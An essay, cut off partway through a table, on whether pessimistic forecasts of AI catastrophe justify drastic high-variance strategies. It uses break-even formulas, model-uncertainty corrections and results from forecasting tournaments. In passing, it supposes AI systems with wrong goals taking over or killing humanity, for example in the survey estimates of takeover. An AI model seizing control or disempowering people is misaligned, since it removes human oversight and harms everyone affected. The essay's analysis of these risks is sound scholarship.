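# How misestimated odds of catastrophe undermine the case for risk-seeking strategies

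## The argument for gambling when success looks unlikely

People who expect a disaster sometimes choose a plan that could rescue them but could also ruin a situation that would have turned out well. Preferring such gambles to steadier courses is called risk-seeking. A patient with a fatal illness may accept an experimental operation, and a football team that is a goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward. The usual defence is that there is little left to lose. The same defence appears in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers expect systems more capable than people to kill or permanently disempower humanity, and where plans to prevent this can be drastic. Whether the defence works depends on how much there was to lose, and people can misjudge that.

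The reasoning is easiest to see in startups. A startup spends its investors' money until revenue covers costs, and it fails if the money runs out first. Graham (2015), an investor who co-founded the startup programme Y Combinator, proposed testing whether a company would reach profitability on its remaining money if its expenses stayed constant and its revenue kept growing as it had over the last several months. A company that would is "default alive", and one that would not is "default dead". Conventional wisdom now holds that a default-dead company should take high-variance bets (bets with widely spread outcomes), because the steady path ends in bankruptcy. It also holds that a default-alive company should not stake much of its value on one bet, even one that is favourable on average.

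The favourite illustration comes from the early days of FedEx. The company had only $5,000 left when the board of General Dynamics refused its founder, Fred Smith, more funding, according to Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack*. On his way home, Smith detoured to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. Flying's *FedEx Founder and Parcel Industry Pioneer Dead at 80*, citing a biography, reports that the fuel bill was $24,000 and that the winnings kept the company going for one more week. Gazeta's *O empresário que salvou a FedEx da falência*, citing a book by Roger Frock, the first head of operations, reports that Frock asked Smith how he could have taken their last $5,000. Smith answered that it made no difference, because without money for the fuel companies the planes could not have flown anyway.

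That answer is more or less the whole argument. Blackjack loses money on average, so as an investment the trip was a bad one. But Smith did not need a good average, he needed $24,000. At a perfectly fair table, the chance of turning $5,000 into $24,000 before losing everything is 5,000/24,000, or about 21%, and the casino's edge pushes it a little lower. A chance of one in five is much better than none. (The story is famous because he won, so it is no evidence about how often such trips work.)

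Graham thinks kill-or-cure strategies suit venture capitalists, who hold shares in many companies and can afford to lose most of them, but not founders, who have one company and want above all to survive. He advises founders to avoid hiring too fast, which he calls the biggest killer of startups that raise money, and guesses that a significant number of the companies killed by overspending might have done well if they had lived. He also reports that half the founders he talks to do not know whether they are default alive or default dead. They could work this out from their companies' accounts, but no comparable accounts exist for the survival of humanity.

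### From companies to catastrophes

The argument appears in a more general form in discussions of AI risk. *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (Ngo, 2018) describes a public debate between Ngo and Ben Pace about the value of going into AI policy. Pace held that people who want to reduce the risk of human extinction should put significant effort into high-variance strategies, and Ngo disagreed. A commenter suggested that the two might simply differ about how well things were going. If the goal is only to clear a threshold, such as survival, someone above it wants as little variance as possible, and someone below it wants as much as possible.

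Another comment pointed out that this cannot be the full explanation, since a higher chance of survival is good at any level of risk. It then described a case where the level does matter: cutting the risk from 32% to 16% is as hard as cutting it from 16% to 8%, and an attempt to halve the risk may double it by accident.

Suppose the attempt is equally likely to halve the risk of catastrophe or double it. If the risk starts at 32%, it becomes 16% or 64%, which averages 40%, so the attempt raises the risk on average. If the risk starts at 90%, it becomes 45% or 100%, since it can't go any higher. That averages 72.5%, so the attempt lowers the risk by 17.5 percentage points on average. The attempt lowers the average risk whenever the starting risk is above two thirds, because a failure then adds less risk than a success removes.

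Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives what may be the strongest current version of this argument to defend building AI far more capable than humans. He compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality, while others have compared it to Russian roulette. People alive today have, on average, about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, then launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

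The threshold is so high because the 40 years people already have are worth only about 3% of the prize. The threshold falls quickly if the prize shrinks. If people gained only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. Even so, a defender of gambling can say that the form of the argument is neither irrational nor reckless, because refusing to act is also a choice with a probability of disaster, and one should compare the two probabilities.

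### The calculation

The comparison requires only three quantities. The baseline chance of success, p, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if nobody takes the gamble. The rescue chance, r, is the probability that the gamble turns what would have been a failure into a success. The damage chance, d, is the probability that it turns what would have been a success into a failure.

A gamble with r = 5% and d = 50% rescues 5% of the situations that would have ended badly and wrecks half of those that would have ended well. If p is 2%, then out of 1,000 situations like the present one, 20 would end well without the gamble and 980 badly. The gamble rescues 49 of the 980 and wrecks 10 of the 20, which raises the number of successes from 20 to 59. If p is 30%, 300 would end well without the gamble and 700 badly. The gamble then rescues 35 and wrecks 150, which lowers the number of successes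 from 300 to 185.

In general, the chance of success after the gamble is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

where the first term is the success that survives the gamble and the second is the failure that the gamble turns around. Subtracting p gives the gain:

(1 − p)r − pd

The gain is zero when r = p(r + d), so the break-even point is

p = r/(r + d)

The gamble raises the overall chance of success below this value and lowers it above this value. With r = 5% and d = 50%, the break-even point is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%.

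| Baseline chance p | Failures rescued, (1 − p)r | Successes wrecked, pd | Chance of success after the gamble | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | +5.0 |
| 2% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% | +3.9 |
| 5% | 4.75% | 2.5% | 7.25% | +2.25 |
| 9.1% | 4.55% | 4.55% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 15% | 4.25% | 7.5% | 11.75% | −3.25 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 18.5% | −11.5 |

Although this plan is ten times as likely to wreck a good situation as to rescue a bad one, it still nearly triples the chance of success when p = 2%, so a pessimist who proposes it has not made an elementary mistake. But the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. The gamble can add at most r, five points, and only when success is otherwise impossible. Gambling in the belief that p is 2% when it is really 30% lowers the chance of success by 11.5 points, while refusing in the belief that p is 30% when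 it is really 2% forgoes a gain of 3.9 points.

The earlier examples fit the same formula. Once the risk is above 50%, the attempt that either halves or doubles it has r = 25% and d = 50%. The break-even point is then a baseline chance of one third, which matches the two-thirds risk found above. For Smith's trip, success means paying the fuel bill, and the harshest assumption about damage is that losing the $5,000 would always have killed a company that would otherwise have found the money elsewhere. Under that assumption, r is about 21%, d is about 79%, and the break-even point is about 21%. Smith was right to go if his chance of finding the money elsewhere that weekend was lower than that. It probably was, since General Dynamics was no longer an option, though Frock evidently disagreed.

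The formula does not include variance, which clears up part of the disagreement between Ngo and Pace. Pace thought that most ambitious projects do nothing and a few accomplish something crucial. He granted that his case for them holds only if the extreme outcomes are mostly good. He was therefore assuming that d is close to zero, which puts the break-even point close to 100% and makes a gamble worth taking however well things are going. Readers of *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* replied that small groups have often changed the world for the worse, citing revolutions and the Black Hand, the secret society linked to the assassination that set off the First World War. If they are right, d is substantial and p matters a great deal. So two people who agree about how grim the outlook is can still disagree about a bold plan.

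### Which errors change the answer

Nobody can know p to within a few percentage points, but this uncertainty does not by itself weaken the pessimist's argument. The gain can also be written as r − p(r + d), which is linear in p. In the running example, each additional percentage point of baseline success reduces the gain by 0.55 points. If r and d do not depend on p, the expected gain depends only on the probability-weighted average of p's possible values.

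Suppose one person is certain that p is 2%, while another is 95% sure that it is 1% but leaves a 5% chance that it is 21%. The second person's average is also 2%, so the gamble adds 3.9 points for both of them, and the second person's uncertainty makes no difference. Now suppose a third person gives 80% to the view that p is 1% and 20% to the view that it is 50%. That average is 10.8%, and the gamble loses about 0.9 points, even though this person still thinks the situation is very likely close to hopeless. The higher average reverses the result, so anyone who objects to the gamble has to give a reason to think the pessimist's average is too low.

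Errors in r and d can also reverse the conclusion, but when p is low, an error in r does so more easily. If p stays at 2% and the gamble would wreck every good situation, so that d is 100% instead of 50%, the gain falls from 3.9 points to 2.9. The gamble still looks right, because there were only two points of success to lose. If d is 50% but the rescue chance r is really 1%, the break-even point drops to just under 2% and the gain disappears. A convinced pessimist's decision therefore depends more on r, and there are systematic reasons to expect estimates of r to be too high. These include the optimizer's curse (the option that looks best tends to do worse than its estimate) and the unilateralist's curse (when any of several people can act alone, the one who misjudges a plan most favourably acts).

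The case for gambling can also fail when each of the three estimates is correct on average, which makes the error harder to notice. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a hopeless condition, where p is 0%, or a hopeful one, where p is 16%. The average is 8%, a little below the break-even point of 9.1%, and with d at 50% in both conditions the gamble gains 0.6 points. Now let d be 10% in the hopeless condition and 90% in the hopeful one. Its average is still 50%, but the damage is now concentrated in the hopeful condition, the only one where there is success to lose. The gamble still gains 4.6 points by rescuing failures, but the loss rises from 4 points to 7.2, so a net gain of 0.6 points becomes a net loss of 2.6.

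This sort of link seems plausible. If the remaining hope rests on, say, rival governments learning to cooperate, then a plan that damages relations between them does the most harm in the cases where that hope was justified. Multiplying the average p by the average d would then understate the harm. A link between p and r can also make averages misleading, because a plan that works mainly in situations that would have gone well anyway prevents catastrophe less often than its average r suggests.

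### What counts as success

All of this assumes that the aim is to maximize the chance of success. With a different aim, the same facts can lead to a different answer.

Some people who expect AI to end badly prefer to measure progress in log odds. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. The scale is appealing because it lets optimists and pessimists agree about the size of an achievement. Suppose a research breakthrough moves an optimist's estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The optimist sees ten times the benefit in percentage points, but the two gains are nearly the same in log odds, at 1.2 bits for the optimist and 1.0 bits for the pessimist.

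Log odds and probability always rank plans the same way when each plan leads to one definite chance of survival. The rankings can differ when a plan could lead to several different chances and somebody averages their log odds. For example, a lottery that gives either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability, has an overall chance of 0.55%, so it is better than a flat 0.5% chance. But the average of its two log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%, so somebody who goes by that average will choose the flat 0.5%.

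The objection to this scoring method is that it is incoherent. The lottery beats the flat 0.5% if one takes the log odds of its overall chance, but loses if one waits for the draw and averages the log odds of the possible results. The chance of survival is the same in both cases, and only the timing of the scoring differs. Someone who scored plans by the second procedure would also have a reason to avoid information, because learning which of the two chances is the real one lowers the expected score from the equivalent of 0.55% to that of 0.32%, although the knowledge harms nobody. The standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, excludes such preferences. When survival and catastrophe are the only outcomes that count, anyone who satisfies its axioms and prefers survival has to choose the plan with the higher overall probability of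 survival.

The difference matters especially for gambles because the log odds of a zero chance are minus infinity. Anyone who averages log odds will therefore reject every plan with a branch that leads to certain failure, however likely the other branches are to succeed. That would rule out nearly all drastic plans for a bad reason.

Log odds are easier to defend as a rule of thumb for somebody who expects to make many more decisions. A gambler offered a 51% chance of doubling all their money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy may sensibly decline, because a bankrupt gambler misses every later bet. Similarly, a movement with poor prospects may do better to collect small improvements than to stake everything now. But the reason in both cases is the value of later opportunities, which the ordinary calculation already includes. Any better chances that may come along are part of p, and a gamble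 that would close them off has a higher d.

A deeper disagreement is about whose survival counts as success. Bostrom's 97% comes from what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who already exist. If success means that those people live for centuries, the chance of success without superintelligence is close to zero, so the case for gambling is strong. That chance may be high if success means that humanity continues, since a species can outlast its present members. Bostrom leaves the analysis of that second case for future work. He notes that his earlier research found that very long delays could in theory be best from an impersonal standpoint, which includes future generations, if they lower the risk of extinction.

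Even within the person-affecting perspective, adding up expected years of life misses a difference that many people care about, between a 96% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 96% of people. If survivors live 1,400 years, both options give an expected 56 years per person, so both score higher than doing nothing, which gives 40. Anyone who would accept the first option and refuse the second has an objective that expected years do not capture, and has to state it before "success", and therefore p, has a definite meaning.

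## Correcting a near-certain forecast of failure for errors in the model

A forecast that gives success a 2% chance normally rests on an argument that almost none of the known ways around the obstacles will work. The 2% follows if that argument is right, but the argument could be wrong. A forecast that leaves out this possibility, called model uncertainty, can be much too confident.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to put it back in. They were writing about the opposite kind of forecast, in which a scientific report concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability that matters is

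P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and suppose the catastrophe would be improbable even then, again at one in a thousand. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

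### How often arguments fail

The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE retract about six papers in every 100,000, but a statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues estimates that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even that is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple calculations. Hospitals give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill the patient. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

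Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the model leaves something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reaction of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Sometimes the background theory is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

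Ord and colleagues divide confidence in an argument into three parts: the chance that the theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculation is correct. If these are 90%, 90% and 99%, multiplying them gives only about 80% confidence in the whole argument.

Similarly, the more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The chance of at least one error is about 0.3% if each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, and 26% if each has a 1 in 100 chance.

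That analysis did contain a flaw, which Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found after the collider had run for five years. The analysis treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but anyone alive will find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw does not show that the forecast was badly wrong.

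### From tiny risks to tiny hopes

The formula works for any event, including survival. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low probability and, symmetrically, lowers an extremely high one. If an argument implies a 98% chance of disaster, doubt about the argument lowers that figure and raises p, the baseline chance of success.

Suppose somebody has 80% trust in a model that gives p = 2%, and thinks p would be 40% if the model is wrong. The average is

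0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 1.6% + 8% = 9.6%

The gamble from the previous section, with a 5% chance of rescuing a failure and a 50% chance of wrecking a success, breaks even at p = 9.1%. It raises the chance of success by 3.9 percentage points at p = 2% but lowers it by 0.28 points at p = 9.6%. This assumes that the rescue and damage chances are the same whether or not the model is right.

The corrected chance of success is 9.6%, and 8 percentage points of that come from cases where the model is wrong. The original forecast left those cases out.

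With one chance in a thousand of a flaw in the model, the corrected figure is 2.04% and the gamble still looks good. In this example, the chance of a flaw has to exceed about 19% to change the answer, and retraction rates and dosing error rates are both well below that. Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters most for extremely small probabilities, and 2% is not extremely small.

A doubt as large as 20% has to be justified by the kind of argument involved. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk model on smaller, more common disasters and having others reproduce the result independently. Nobody can do much of either with a forecast about machines that don't exist yet. Such forecasts also depend more on disputed theory than on arithmetic, and Kelvin's mistake was in his theory. A doubt of 20% seems modest for such an argument, though this is a judgement and no one has measured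 the error rate.

Trust in an argument also limits how far it can lower a probability. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can reduce a probability by at most a factor of 100. With an 80% chance, the limit is a factor of five. If the chance of success would be 40% without the argument, it can't fall below 8% with it, even if the argument implies that success is impossible.

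### Why a very low estimate is more likely to rise

An estimate that puts the chance of success at 1% can be too high by at most one percentage point, but it can be too low by up to 99. This is the simplest reason to suspect that a near-certain forecast of failure is too pessimistic. Suppose that whenever the 1% is wrong, the right figure is either zero or 30%. The estimate is then either one point too high or 29 points too low, so the average stays at 1% only if the first error is 29 times as common as the second.

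However, having more room to rise than to fall is not enough reason to raise a low probability. A ticket in a lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance of winning. That estimate could also be far too low and could hardly be too high, yet there is no reason to raise it. As *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains, the lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it was rigged for this ticket than for any other. A person would start at one in a billion without any evidence, so the estimate doesn't depend on evidence that could be wrong.

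Suppose an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Somebody who knew nothing about the election would start near 50%, and only very strong evidence could justify moving so far from there. If the program has a bug, the evidence is weaker than it looked and the estimate should move back towards 50%. The essay argues that this holds even if the bug is just as likely to have made the figure too low as too high. It gives the example of a person who got the figure by hallucinating an angel announcing it. Nobody would accept that figure on the grounds that it might as easily be too low as too high.

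The argument from the floor therefore needs a second premise, that specific reasoning lowered the estimate of success. Forecasts of catastrophe from AI usually meet this condition, since forecasters give reasons why each hope will fail. But someone who gave success a one-in-a-hundred chance before hearing any of those reasons would not have to raise that estimate on learning that the reasons were bad.

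### Yudkowsky's rocket

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, says that he must be wrong about something but doesn't find this encouraging. In a podcast interview that Pope (2023) discusses in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a rocket for the first time. The builder should expect to make mistakes, but would be surprised if one made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel. If errors in hard engineering mostly make things worse, learning that one's model is wrong should not bring much hope.

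The engineering record gives him a good deal of support. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the risks engineers calculated with those that later emerged. Just before the Space Shuttle Challenger's final flight, the risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed assessment at that time would have found. They put the risk of a nuclear reactor's core melting at 4 to 10 times what the first full-scale safety study had predicted. A longer version by Benjamin and colleagues adds that the Apollo, Shuttle, Hubble and James Webb programmes cost between three and nearly five times their early estimates.

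But all of these forecasts came from people who expected their project to work. A small predicted risk of an accident has much more room to go up than down, so we would also expect these cases from the argument from the floor. They show that builders underestimate trouble, but they are weak evidence about people who predict that somebody else's project will fail.

Pope makes this objection. On his account, Yudkowsky is not the engineer explaining why the rocket will fly. He is an outside commentator giving reasons why it can't. If the engineer turns out to be wrong about something, the odds of a successful flight should go down, and if the commentator does, they should go up. Pope can think of only one exception. Somebody might have started out giving humanity one chance in a million, then found encouraging evidence and raised the figure to one in 10,000. For that person, discovering a mistake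 would be bad news. Pope sees no sign that this describes Yudkowsky. (He allows that the comparison may have been aimed at optimists, and has no quarrel with that use of it beyond his doubts about comparing AI to rockets at all.)

Rocketry has a possible example of an error in the other direction. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) reports that a NASA risk assessment during the Apollo programme put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. However, NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* introduces the story with "Legend has it" and describes the calculation only as one "of some sort". Jones also says that awareness of the danger led to an intense focus on safety after the Apollo 1 fire. The estimate may therefore have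 been reasonable when NASA made it but out of date by the time anybody flew. That would still matter to a person choosing a gamble, because p has to account for the efforts people will make once they are frightened.

The rocket comparison also gives a less gloomy forecast than Yudkowsky's own. For 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999, Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit. That is four times the long-run failure rate, but about 72% of those early launches still succeeded. The count omits projects that never reached a launch pad, and the engineers could learn from each explosion. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the rocket alignment problem part 2* makes a similar point. If deploying powerful AI safely is exactly as hard as getting a rocket with twice the thrust of anything tested to fly correctly the first time,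 the added difficulty over the usual way of building rockets might amount to a manageable increase in cost.

The objection still stands, because bad surprises can be more common than good ones without ruling them out. Take the model that gives p = 2%, with 80% trust. Suppose that in nine of every ten cases where the model is wrong, p is actually zero, and in the tenth it is 40%. The average if the model is wrong is then 4%, and the corrected p is 2.4%. The correction would raise the estimate unless the hopeless cases were at least 19 times as common as the hopeful ones. But at 2.4% the gamble still gains about 3.7 points, almost as much as before.

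Yudkowsky's point therefore supports the view that the correction may be too small to affect the decision, but not the view that doubt should make a pessimist more pessimistic. The 40% in the earlier example has to be an average over all the ways the model could be wrong, including those that make matters worse. If half of them leave no chance of success, the other half must average 80%.

### Counting the same doubt twice

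The correction is meant for estimates that assume the argument is right, but many people already allow for mistakes before they give a number. Suppose a forecaster thinks success is impossible if their argument is right, but sees a 5% chance that it is wrong, in which case success would have a 40% chance. Their overall estimate is 0.05 × 40%, or 2%. This is the same number as before, but it already includes the chance of error. Applying the 80/20 correction would count the same doubt twice, raising the estimate to 9.6% and making a good gamble look like a bad one.

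In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech about facing very poor odds, Speyer warns against confusing the probability inside one's best model with one's overall probability. The first may be considerably more pessimistic, because the second allows for things nobody has thought of. A person who feels the situation is hopeless may be reporting the first while planning as though it were the second.

The verdict here depends heavily on whether the 2% already includes model error. If there is an even chance that it does, the right figure is halfway between 2% and 9.6%, or 5.8%, and the gamble gains 1.8 points. The correction reverses the verdict only if one is at least about 93% sure that nobody has already made it. The original case tolerates much more doubt. Ord and colleagues consider a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and that one should take safety reports at face value, and the probability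 in their example still rises a hundredfold, from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

Asking forecasters how success would most likely come about often shows whether their estimate accounts for errors in the model. If they say that one of the known plans would have worked after all, the estimate probably assumes the model is right. An answer like "I would have misunderstood something basic" suggests that they have thought about model error, though they may not have given it much weight.

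To check whether a forecast gives enough weight to errors in the model, we can ask the forecaster how likely the main argument is to fail and what the chance of success would be if it did. Somebody who answers 15% and 40% is committed to an overall chance of success of at least 6%, since 0.15 × 40% is 6%. If they also put the chance of success at 2%, then either that figure is conditional on the argument being sound or the three numbers are inconsistent.

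It also helps to ask which kinds of error the forecaster considered. Trying a range of values for the speed of AI progress, for instance, is useful, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the whole theory of how AI systems acquire goals is mistaken. An estimate made that way may still need part of the correction. Even an estimate meant to cover every kind of error can be too confident, and the forecaster's track record can help show whether it is.

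### If the model is wrong, what then?

The 40% is the weakest number in the calculation, yet the answer depends heavily on it, as the running example shows. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the corresponding number is the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails. They also say it is the weakest number, and doubt that anyone has much idea what value to give it.

| Chance of success if the model is wrong | Corrected p with 80% trust | Gain from the gamble in points | Doubt above which the gamble loses |
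|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | +3.6 | none is enough |
| 10% | 3.6% | +3.0 | 89% |
| 20% | 5.6% | +1.9 | 39% |
| 40% | 9.6% | −0.3 | 19% |
| 60% | 13.6% | −2.5 | 12% |

The obvious choice is the estimate one would have had without the argument, as in the election example, but that estimate isn't always clear. The election essay uses 50%, but notes in a footnote that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. For the survival of humanity, an even split is hard to defend because it depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Success gets a half if the alternative is "catastrophe", and a third if the alternatives are "extinction" and "permanent loss of control". Humanity's survival of every technology so far suggests a high figure, but this evidence has the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider analysis, which is that nobody would be here to record the other result.

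A pessimist may also have a second argument that still counts if the first fails, in which case the estimate should not go all the way back to the starting point. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for layering its arguments in this way. The study argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Suppose a pessimist has a second argument that gives success a 5% chance, trusts it 70%, and would put the chance at 40% if both arguments failed. The chance of success if the first model is wrong is then 15.5%, the corrected p is 4.7%, and the gamble is favourable again. This only works if the arguments are independent, since two arguments that both assume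 very sudden AI progress can fail together.

Choosing the two numbers separately can also exaggerate the correction, because each may rest on a different definition of "wrong". A doubt of 20% is easy to justify if "wrong" includes every error, but most errors are small, and many would only change 2% into 3%. If "wrong" means that the argument collapses, 40% may be reasonable, but a collapse is less likely than a small error. If only a quarter of the errors make the argument collapse and the rest leave p at 3%, the corrected figure is about 4%.

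Nobody can estimate well how likely an outcome is if the model is wrong, so it is better to calculate what that probability would have to be to justify the decision, and then judge whether it is plausible. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and that the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of a serious flaw. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

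For the gamble with 80% trust, the corresponding threshold is about 37%. A person should refuse the gamble if they are confident that the chance of success would be well above 37% if the model is wrong, and accept if they are confident that it would be well below. A person who can only say that it lies between 10% and 60%, with every value equally likely, has an average of 35% and a corrected p of 8.6%. The gamble then gains 0.27 points, and raising the damage chance from 50% to 54% would erase that gain.

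## Checking the forecast against forecasters' records

We can judge a forecast without settling the argument behind it by looking at how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, because no one would be left to score a correct prediction. But people who forecast extinction also make predictions about nearer events, and researchers have begun to score those. Researchers have also asked large groups for their odds of catastrophe, so we can see how unusual a forecast of near-certain failure is.

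### The persuasion tournament

The most ambitious attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 89 participants were experts on such threats. The other 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions in politics and economics. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and explained their reasoning in writing, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

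The tournament counted it as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. (The expert medians come from only about 30 people.)

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. This would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially, but Karger and colleagues find it less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried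 about AI did make extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. That counts somewhat against confident pessimists, though the superforecasters hardly changed their views either.

The format may also have been to blame. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups' backgrounds also differed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The divide remained in April 2023, when the institute recruited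 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants for a second study of why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers instead asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded the people who came closest. These people tended to give lower odds of disaster. The five AI experts who did best had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. However, Hadshar points out that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and have spent a lot of time talking to each other. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that they can predict a catastrophe.

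### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their various long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants did not tend to give higher or lower odds of catastrophe.

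So the record so far gives no reason to trust the optimists more than the pessimists, or the reverse. Even a correlation might not have settled much, because someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen in 2024 without being good at predicting how machines that nobody has built will behave.

A comparison with other forecasters supports the same conclusion. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that 13 forecasters from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a 25% chance that AI with the wrong goals would take over by 2100. The superforecasters' 2.13% was for AI killing a tenth of humanity, which a takeover might not do, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

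Forecasters did make one consistent error on the scored questions, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected much more progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they did not underrate technology in general.

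The error has continued. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its expert panel to forecast the time horizon of AI systems, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. The horizon is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that it had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

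This should worry anyone reassured by the low estimates, because people who expect slow progress will tend to expect little danger from it. The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. "Catastrophe" again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Correcting an expert's expectation from slow to rapid progress could therefore multiply their estimate of the risk by five.

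Assuming rapid progress would still leave the experts far from the pessimists. The gamble in the running example is worth taking only if the chance of success is below 9.1%, which means a risk of catastrophe above 90.9%, or odds of 10 to 1. The experts' 10% risk under rapid progress is odds of 1 to 9, so their odds would have to be wrong by a factor of 90. Going from slow to rapid progress changes their odds by a factor of only a little over five. They could be that wrong, but underestimating the speed of AI progress would not be enough to explain it.

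### What the surveys asked

Estimates of "catastrophe" from AI run from under 1% to 70%, and much of this spread comes from the definitions.

| Source | What has to happen | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
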